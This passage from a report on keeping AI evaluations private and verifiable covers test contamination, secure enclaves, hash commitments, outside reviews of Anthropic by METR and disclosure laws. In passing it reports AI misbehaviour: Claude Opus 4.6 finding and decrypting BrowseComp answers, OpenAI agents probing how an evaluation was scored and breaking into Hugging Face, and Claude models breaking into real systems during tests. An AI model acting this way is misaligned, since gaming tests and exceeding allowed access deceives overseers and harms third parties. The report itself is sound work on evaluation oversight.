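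ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leaves many of the private set's mechanics out of the public set, which makes it harder to prepare for the private set. But even a model that never trained on the public set may then score higher on it, so a gap between public and private scores is only weak evidence of contamination.

### Limiting who has copies

The private questions should stay on a few computers that the institute controls, and each writer should see only the questions they wrote. If several people need copies, the institute can vary the wording slightly in each, so that it can trace a leaked question to the person whose copy it came from.

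The funder of a test may expect a copy too. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the FrontierMath problems it commissioned. Epoch AI may test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it can't show the questions and answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. An outside reviewer would therefore need consent from OpenAI, whose own models are tested on the problems, to check them.

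Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the test in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying or who would see their work. Epoch AI has since apologised for communicating badly and promised to disclose such arrangements from the start.

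In the comments on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the problems for training. It added that AI companies benefit from having uncontaminated tests and that OpenAI had supported the held-out set. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a verbal promise is hard to enforce, and a ban on training still lets a company use the problems to choose between versions of a model or to decide which areas of mathematics to work on.

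The held-out set in Tiers 1–3 is also only partly held out, because OpenAI has the problem statements but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions protected the test better when models could solve few of the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro can solve 42% of them, so a developer could now run a model many times on each problem and collect the answers the runs agree on. The 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 are better protected, because OpenAI did not receive their statements either.

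### Recording what each use reveals

For every use of a private question, the institute should record the date, the exact model, whose computers it ran on, and who learned the score, because each use reveals something even if nobody copies the file.

Epoch AI staff tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because technical problems prevented them from running it in the usual way. As a result, all 48 Tier 4 problems, including the 20 held out from OpenAI, passed through OpenAI's servers. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept a usable record of them.

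ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, divides its hidden tasks according to this risk. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" tasks, which ARC Prize sends to commercial models over the internet, and 120 fully private ones, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Companies must agree not to retain the semi-private tasks, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some may leak over time. The fully private set is for competition entries that run without internet access, so it can't be used on models available only through a company's servers, which include many of the strongest. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 only on the semi-private set for this reason, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*.

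Repeated scoring leaks information about a private test set, as the first version of ARC-AGI shows. Four competitions used the same 100 private tasks and gave competitors about 10,000 scores on them. Suppose a team adds a rule for symmetrical puzzles to its program and keeps it because the score rises by three tasks, then tries another rule and drops it because the score doesn't change. After many rounds, the program contains the rules that happen to suit those 100 tasks, and its score overstates how well it would do on new ones.

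*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) proposed using one hidden test set for the running scores and a separate one for the final result. ARC-AGI-2 adopted this split, with semi-private tasks for the running scores and private tasks for the final result. Competitors can still tune their programs to the semi-private tasks, but they get no running scores on the private ones.

Heron's plan already keeps the final exercises separate from those used for tuning. If Tarn needs an early indication from the final exercises, the institute can tell it only whether Heron is below both thresholds, between them or above both. Tarn then receives one of three answers instead of one of 41 scores. It would learn even less if the plan allowed only one such report.

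A log is most useful if the institute also keeps some questions that no model has received. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), MLCommons, which makes AI benchmarks, has such a reserve for its safety test AILuminate. If Tarn's next model does better on private questions that have passed through Tarn's servers than on reserve questions of equal difficulty, some of the used questions may have leaked. The same calculation as before shows whether the gap could be due to chance, but the check exposes the reserve questions too.

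### Retiring questions

The institute should decide in advance when to retire a question, because otherwise it could drop inconvenient ones after seeing a model's score. It might retire any question that appears online, that a model recites, or that has passed through developers' servers a fixed number of times. ARC Prize releases a new version of its test about once a year, partly because the old tasks have been so widely exposed.

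New questions may be harder or easier than the ones they replace. To compare scores from different years, the institute can replace a third of the questions at a time and look at how models do on the questions both versions share. The institute can add harmless retired questions to the public set, but should not use them to detect contamination, because some developers' servers have already received them.

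### Canary strings and encrypted answers

A canary string is a long random code that a test's makers put in every file they publish. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete the files that contain it. Outsiders can ask a finished model to complete the code, and a model that succeeds was almost certainly trained on a page that included it.

A canary string, a unique code that marks test files so they can be kept out of training data, works only if developers filter for it and copies of the test keep it. People who paste a question into a forum post will probably leave it out, as will programs that reword questions for use as training data. In 2023 OpenAI reported that parts of BIG-bench, a large public test with a canary string, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of the model's published results. A canary string can't show how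 much a leak raised the score, and a model that can't reproduce the string may still have learned the questions from copies without it.

Some makers instead publish the questions and encrypt the answers. They often publish the means of decrypting them too, so that researchers can use the test. Encryption keeps readable answers out of most training data, but it is weak protection against a model that can search the web and run code. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a test of web research called BrowseComp, had guessed which test it was, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them.

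Encryption protects the answers much better if the institute keeps the key secret, but then outsiders can't use the encrypted answers it publishes. The scoring code needs protection too, because METR found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that misbehaved during an evaluation had mainly been trying to learn how it was scored.

### The mutual privacy problem

The surest way to keep test questions from Tarn would be to run Heron on the institute's own computers, but Tarn would have to hand over Heron's weights, which would be valuable to a competitor and dangerous in an attacker's hands. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer has given an outside evaluator an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a test secret.

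Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. The model's owner, M, wants to hide some information, P_M, from the evaluator, E, and the evaluator wants to hide some information, P_E, from the owner. Each may also require information that the other has, R_M for the owner and R_E for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty, meaning that each side may require something the other wants to hide.

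The definition counts assurances as information, which matters because Tarn does not need to read the questions themselves, only to know that the testers are staying within the agreed limits and keeping Heron secure. The easiest way to find out is to watch the testers work, but that reveals the questions. The institute needs to know that the model it tests is the one Tarn will release. Tarn could give each version an arbitrary identification number without disclosing how the model works, but someone would still have to verify that the number was genuine.

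Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the danger with Volkswagen, whose cars used steering position, speed and other signals to recognise an official emissions test. The cars polluted more on the road than in the test. An AI developer wouldn't need such a detector, because it usually knows when its model is being tested and controls the model throughout.

Present arrangements protect the developer better than the evaluator. Testing is mostly voluntary, so a developer who dislikes the evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. Some companies offer not to retain data, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether they do so for outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify it. They discuss three kinds of remedy:

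- A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.
- Cryptography could let one side prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. Existing proposals for such audits protect the model but assume that its owner can see the test. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on proving that a company keeps no record of an evaluator's questions.
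- Special hardware could process the model and the questions without revealing either to the other side. When they wrote, someone had tried this only on a small scale.

Hiding the test from the developer can also lead evaluators to miss worrying behaviour. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and information so they can find such behaviour independently. A pre-agreed plan allows some of both, since Tarn can suggest ways to bring out Heron's abilities without seeing the final exercises.

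### Testing inside a secure enclave

The hardware remedy has advanced furthest. A secure enclave is a protected environment inside a computer chip, which encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one together:

1. One side starts an enclave, usually on rented cloud computers.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside. Each side checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software it trusts.
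3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews and approves the code that the other wants to run. It can keep parts of its own code secret if a tool confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should get them, and shuts down.

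The non-profit organisation OpenMined, which makes the software for this, tried it in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test in which the old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and running the test took about one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined acknowledges this pilot did not reach the main goal, because neither side had a real secret to protect.

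Two pilots in 2026 did use real secrets. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on reserve questions from AILuminate. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own prompts, written to draw out content harmful in Singapore. The pilots show that the method can work, but Trask and colleagues describe only the set-up and not the model's scores, so it is unclear whether the method changes the results.

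Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical paper gives reasons to be more cautious. The evaluator, AVERI, knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the software handling its prompts, because Gemini relied on some proprietary code that the team could not replace. Outsiders also can't confirm that the enclave's operating system contains only what is in its public source code, because they can't rebuild an identical copy from that code.

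The security argument also depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not conspiring against the user. In these pilots, Google owned the model and was also the cloud provider, and its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. So the evaluators still had to trust the company they were testing, though far less than if they had sent it their questions directly. Using a different cloud provider and an independent verification service would strengthen the guarantee.

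The US government is exploring the same technology. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined. The two plan to study how to test AI when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. CAISI was not a partner in the Gemini pilots. In early December, NIST's news list for CAISI included the agreement but no results from it.

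Enclaves suit a fixed list of written questions better than they suit Heron's hacking exercises. The Gemini pilots used a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between processors could reveal secrets about a model. For Heron, the enclave would also have to contain the simulated computer systems that the model attacks. The testers plan to spend two weeks improving their prompts and to train Heron further, and Tarn might have to approve each new piece of code before it could run there. The institute could do that work outside the enclave on the 116 tuning exercises, then use the enclave only for the final 40.

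## Proving that a private plan was fixed in advance and letting reviewers check it

An enclave can hide the final 40 exercises from Tarn, but it doesn't show anyone else that the institute chose them in March. The same problem applies to every part of a plan that stays private until the results come out. If the institute publishes the number of biology questions on each topic in November, readers have to trust that the numbers haven't changed since March. A cryptographic commitment solves this problem easily, but someone still has to read the plan to judge whether it was any good.

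### Publishing a fingerprint of the plan

A commitment relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, which is widely used, always gives 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop to the sentence produces a hash that begins ef537f25.

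Suppose the institute has drawn Heron's lower threshold at random from the range 7 to 13 and wants to hide the number from Tarn until after the test. It could proceed as follows:

1. The institute writes the threshold and any other private parts of the plan into one file.
2. A computer generates a long random string, and the institute adds it to the file.
3. The institute runs the file through SHA-256 and publishes the hash in a dated place that neither side can alter later, such as a printed newspaper.
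4. The institute tests Heron.
5. It releases the file, including the random string. Anyone can run the file through SHA-256 and compare the result with the hash in the newspaper.

If the two match, the institute must have had this exact file in March, because nobody has publicly shown a way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Older functions such as SHA-1 are less safe. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch research centre CWI made two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, so an institute that used SHA-1 could in principle prepare two plans and decide later which to reveal.

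The random string prevents Tarn from finding the number by trial and error. Tarn may know the wording of everything except the number, which has only seven possible values. Without the string, it could hash all seven versions and see which matched. With a random string of 256 bits, it would also have to guess the string, which has about 10^77 possible values.

The institute has to keep the random string and an unaltered copy of the file. Saving the file again in a word processor can change hidden data and therefore the hash. If the institute loses the random string, it can never prove what it committed to.

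### Revealing some items with a hash tree

A single hash covers the whole file, so reviewers can't check it without seeing the whole file. That doesn't suit the biology test, whose 30 questions about dangerous viruses must stay private permanently. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets reviewers check the questions the institute reveals without seeing the rest.

Suppose a test has eight questions. The institute adds a different random string to each question and hashes each result, which produces h1 to h8. It joins h1 and h2 and hashes the pair to get h12, then does the same with the other pairs. It keeps joining and hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. It publishes the root before the test.

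To reveal question 3, the institute releases the question, its random string and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. A reader then does the following:

1. Hash question 3 with its string to get h3.
2. Join h3 and h4 and hash them to get h34.
3. Join h12 and h34 and hash them to get h1234.
4. Join h1234 and h5678 and hash them. The result should equal the published root.

If it does, question 3 was in the set from the start, and the reader has learned nothing about the other seven. With 120 questions, each proof would need at most seven extra hashes, and with 600, at most ten. The separate random strings matter because the institute has to release h4. Without a string, someone with a leaked question could hash it and find out whether it was question 4.

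For a test as short as Heron's, the institute could publish a list of hashes, one for each question. A list works as well as a tree here and is easier to explain. A tree is more useful for a bank of many thousands of items, because the institute only has to publish one hash.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that an institute has not changed its plan, but the plan may still be useless. For example, a plan to "test Heron thoroughly" would match its hash even though it specifies no tests.

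A match also doesn't show that the institute committed to only one plan. The institute could publish the roots of five different sets of 40 exercises, run Heron on all five and reveal only the set with the lowest score. If Heron has a 30% chance of solving each exercise, it will score below the threshold of 10 on any one set about 20% of the time, but the lowest of five scores will be below 10 about 67% of the time. The obvious remedy is a public register with one entry for each test of each model, and a rule that the institute must eventually account for every hash it publishes.

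A hash also can't show who has seen the file. If someone at the institute emailed the exercises to Tarn in April, the hash would still match in November. Tarn could have tried similar exercises on an early version of Heron before signing the plan. A match also doesn't prove that the testers followed the plan. Reviewers need logs of the test to check that.

Nothing forces the institute to open its commitment. If the results are embarrassing, it can refuse or claim to have lost the random string. Readers will be suspicious, but they won't learn what the plan required.

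### Lodging the plan with a third party

A simpler option is to give a copy of the plan to a third party, such as a university or a law firm, which records the date and releases the plan when the agreement requires it. The third party can do this even if Tarn and the institute would prefer to withhold the plan. It can also read the plan and ask for vague rules to be clarified before testing starts. This arrangement needs no special software, and most readers will understand it at once.

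But readers then have to trust the third party to be honest about the date and the contents, and Tarn has to trust it with secrets. Even careful organisations can be targets, as METR (2026) showed when it described two security incidents in the spring. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive but considered both incidents near misses.

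The institute can both publish a hash of the plan and lodge the file with a third party, which takes little more work than doing only one. The third party then can't alter the plan without someone noticing, and the institute can't stop its release. Because every extra copy of the test items could leak, the institute can keep those itself, publish their hashes and show the items to a reviewer on its own premises.

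Neither method seems to be common in AI evaluation. No frontier developer or government institute appears to have published the hash of an evaluation plan and later released the plan. The nearest examples are the study that registered its plan before companies released the models, CAISI's choice of benchmarks in advance, and the Gemini pilots, where a signed hash identified the software in the enclave. STREAM allows developers to deposit their criteria with a third party, but that doesn't show that any have. Hashing a file takes seconds, so the obstacle is probably a lack of demand.

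Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, are harder to use. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) judge that both these proofs and secure enclaves probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

### Checking a sample

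A reviewer who may see the private items can't always read all of them. Reading a random sample works well if faults are fairly common. If 5% of a large set of items are faulty, each randomly chosen item has a 95% chance of being sound, so the chance that a sample of 60 contains no faulty item is

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046, or about 5%.

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one faulty question, a reviewer would need to check about 29 questions if 10% were faulty and about 299 if 1% were. Finding no faults in a sample of 60 is good evidence that fewer than about 5% of the questions are faulty. In a bank of 600, almost 30 could still be faulty.

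This assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault, but the experts who checked SWE-bench Verified missed some. If the reviewer notices only 60% of the faults in the items they read, the chance of finding none in a sample of 60 items rises from 5% to about 16%.

Sampling saves little work on a short test. If 2 of Heron's 40 final exercises are faulty, a reviewer who checks 20 of them will miss both about 24% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 31 checks, so it makes more sense to check all 40. The reviewer should also read the scoring rules and thresholds in full, since one bad rule can invalidate the whole test.

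The institute should publish the root of its hash tree before the reviewer chooses the sample, perhaps with numbers from a public lottery. The institute then can't swap a bad exercise for a good one after learning which were chosen. If it could choose or predict the sample, 60 clean items would prove very little.

Random samples are a poor way to find rare events in test logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The search found three incidents. If each incident took up one transcript, a reviewer would have needed to read about 89,000 transcripts at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

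The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered them only while collecting material to share with METR, so preparing for outside review helped expose the gap before METR had read anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best-documented recent case of confidential review involved a company's finished risk report rather than a plan agreed in advance, but the problems of access and publication are much the same. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from its models. One section covers misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In it, Anthropic argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities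 and that its safeguards would probably prevent or limit most kinds of catastrophic harm. Those safeguards include automated monitoring of how the models behave inside the company.

Three METR researchers read the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied on that document alone and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and changed none of its conclusions.

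The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they believed its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

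Someone who read only the public report could therefore have reached METR's conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much. That mistake would matter more as models improve and their limited capabilities stop being a protection. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, but the public still can't judge how weak the monitoring was, because the examples remained private.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see exactly what the public would miss. For a later review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that were missing from the public version and got answers to about two dozen questions. A reviewer of Heron's plan should see both the private and public versions, to check whether the public summary is fair, and should be able to ask questions,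 because the answers may include facts that Tarn never wrote down.

### How much access a reviewer needs

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels so that developers and evaluators can state clearly what an outside evaluator received. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time. The levels are meant to match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

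| | Access level 1 | Access level 2 | Access level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Evaluators can question it, read its reasoning, turn off its filters and use versions that do not refuse | Evaluators can also train it further and see how likely it was to choose each word | Evaluators can also inspect and alter its internal workings |
| Information about the developer's own tests | Statements about the results, such as whether any conflict with the evaluators' findings | Detailed descriptions of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
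| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Possible use | A minor update or a low-risk model | A model with a significant jump in capabilities | A model whose release depends on the results |

In early 2026, some outside evaluators did not get even the first level of access. Those testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week with the model. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying the deepest access on a model with private weights. They believe companies could already offer the second level without serious security risks. Because they relied on public information, they may have missed more generous private arrangements.

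Heron's testers have 25 business days and may train the model further, so they are at the second level in those respects. The row about the developer's own tests matters most for checking a plan. If Tarn says only that its internal results don't contradict the institute's, as OpenAI once assured METR, a reviewer can't tell whether Tarn tested ten versions of Heron and submitted the one with the lowest score. Full reports and transcripts would make this kind of selection much harder to hide.

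An access level describes only what evaluators could see. METR's October review involved a detailed internal report but no new tests of the models, so a single level would describe it badly. Reviewers should report each kind of access separately, along with the time they spent.

### Reviewers who depend on the developer

A company that voluntarily gives a reviewer access can usually withdraw it. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

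In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. METR refuses payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Some of the post is speculation, such as its account of why METR was given a grant, but the objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

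So far, METR doesn't seem to have lost access by criticizing Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) stated that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In May, after Anthropic proposed changes, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. It would be a harder test if a reviewer thought the risk was too high for the company to continue, but both of METR's reviews of the August report agreed that the risk was low.

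Tarn could address much of this objection in the contract. The reviewer's access should last for a fixed period that covers several models, and Tarn should be able to end it early only for listed reasons, such as a leak. If Tarn ends it early, the reviewer should be free to publish the reason. Someone other than Tarn, perhaps the institute, should choose the reviewer and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute.

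The contract should also list the questions the reviewer will investigate and let the reviewer disclose if Tarn withdraws one. Readers know from METR's disclosure that Anthropic dropped a planned check during METR's next assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check concerned how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Personal ties are harder to deal with. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which is an easy rule to follow. During the same assessment, one member of METR's team disclosed that they had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Heron's contract could go further and ban job talks with Tarn during the review and for a year afterwards. That would protect the reviewer's reputation but might drive away some of the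 few people with the right skills.

### Findings that reviewers can't publish

A reviewer may be able to share very little of the great deal they learn. METR next assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

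Readers can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. These terms are better than those for the misalignment review, which Anthropic could have vetoed entirely, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

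Cotra, who works at METR, wants reviewers to publish as much evidence as they can, not only a verdict. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this would let companies learn from one another, bring in scientists who don't profit from faster development, and let outsiders see which evaluators are competent. The last benefit answers part of SE Gyges's complaint, because a reviewer that favors its friends is easier to catch if it has to show its evidence. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time will always leave gaps. METR's own report on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code.

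Even partial publication can correct a misleading impression. Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer allowed to publish only "we agree that the risk is low" would have had to omit these details.

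For Heron, the contract should give Tarn ten working days to comment on the review but no veto. Tarn could remove details that would help an attacker or a competitor, but never the reviewer's conclusion or the fact that the reviewer disagreed. The reviewer could always state what kind of material Tarn had removed, why, and whether the conclusion depended on it. If Tarn and the reviewer disagreed about a redaction, a second reviewer with access to the full text would decide. Redactions made for commercial reasons would expire after a set time, perhaps a year, while those that protect dangerous information could last longer.

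### Too few reviewers

SE Gyges cites a count of about 35 employees at METR, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and is in early talks with others. Even so, there are too few specialists to examine everything every frontier developer does.

Checking a plan takes far less work than examining a whole company. If a biologist needs 20 minutes for each of Heron's 120 biology questions, reading them all takes 40 hours, or about a working week. The scoring rules and the record of changes might take a few more days. Since Tarn and the institute sign the plan in March, they can book that biologist six months before the test. Charnock and colleagues also suggest saving time by using standard terms instead of negotiating new ones for each review, and by appointing one person at the company to deal with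 the evaluators.

Adding reviewers also lets more people know the secrets, and reviewers who work for several companies might accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Other industries limit this risk with accounts that expire, supervised reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. The biologist could read the 30 questions about dangerous viruses in a supervised room at the institute and leave without a copy.

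## What laws and company policies require to be published

Tarn's contract with its reviewer determines who sees the private parts of Heron's plan, but Tarn also has legal duties to publish. California and the European Union already require large AI developers to disclose some information about their safety tests, and New York will from 1 January 2027. These laws cover a company's general testing policy and a summary of its results, but none requires it to publish its test plan for a particular model before testing begins.

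### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Suppose Tarn is one of them.

Tarn must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities and using outside testers. If Tarn makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" Heron's release. The report must contain "summaries" of Tarn's risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Giving Heron to the institute for testing doesn't count as a release, so Tarn can wait until the testing is over to publish the report.

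Some information goes only to the state. Tarn must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company, and these summaries are exempt from the public records law. A bill analysis from the California Legislature shows that late amendments removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure rules. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

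Tarn may redact its public documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. But SB 53 doesn't require any official to compare the two versions. The Attorney General could seek the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect something. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't require them.

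A company can also leave information out without redacting it. Because the transparency report contains only summaries, Tarn could write that Heron "stayed below our threshold for cyber risk" and omit the threshold, the score and the number of attempts. These omissions aren't redactions, so Tarn wouldn't have to justify them. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements, but it doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be.

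Heron's hacking test may not fall under SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". In the test's scenario, a person breaks into the water company with Heron's help. If that person directs the attack, it seems to meet none of these conditions, however many people it harms. Heron's biology test fits the definition much better.

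### New York

New York's legislature passed a more demanding bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have required developers to have a safety protocol detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain whether the protocol has been followed" (DLA Piper, 2025), and to keep records that would let a third party repeat their tests. The Attorney General could have seen the unredacted protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

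Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced most of the text with California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scopes as identical apart from a few qualifiers. The laws also share the same definition of catastrophic risk, grounds for redaction and duty to explain redactions.

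One difference is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. That might require Tarn to name the kinds of tests it runs. It probably wouldn't require Tarn to publish the number 10, since a company can describe in detail how it sets thresholds without stating them.

The more important difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It can consider further publication rules, including rules on "sharing plans and protocols" and on sending frameworks to the office. The wording is loose, but it might let New York require companies to disclose test plans without a new law. The office could also ask for unredacted frameworks, which would let someone check the redactions.

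EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January, and that the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit on 17 November. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The auditor checks whether the company complied, so one with a vague framework will still pass easily.

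### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to document its tests, including a "detailed description of the evaluation strategies" with their criteria and metrics. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can demand this documentation, but the public cannot.

Most large developers follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission describes the code's Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the whole code, xAI has signed only this chapter, and Meta has refused to sign.

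Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up a chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* with input from companies and civil society. It requires two documents. The Framework describes the company's general approach, including measurable risk tiers and the points during development when it will run extra tests. The Model Report covers one model and explains why the company considers it safe enough to release. The company must send the AI Office the unredacted Framework within five business days of completing it, and must normally send the Model Report by the time it releases the model.

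The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This lets the regulator do a small version of the sampling check that a trusted reviewer would do. For Heron, Tarn couldn't supply samples from the institute's 40 final exercises because it has never seen them. The institute would presumably have to send them to the AI Office directly.

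The company publishes a "summarised version" of both documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Nobody has to approve the summary before publication, but the AI Office can compare it with the original, which California's officials can't routinely do. The code also treats large-scale cyberattacks as a systemic risk whether or not a human directs them, so Heron's hacking test falls more clearly within its scope.

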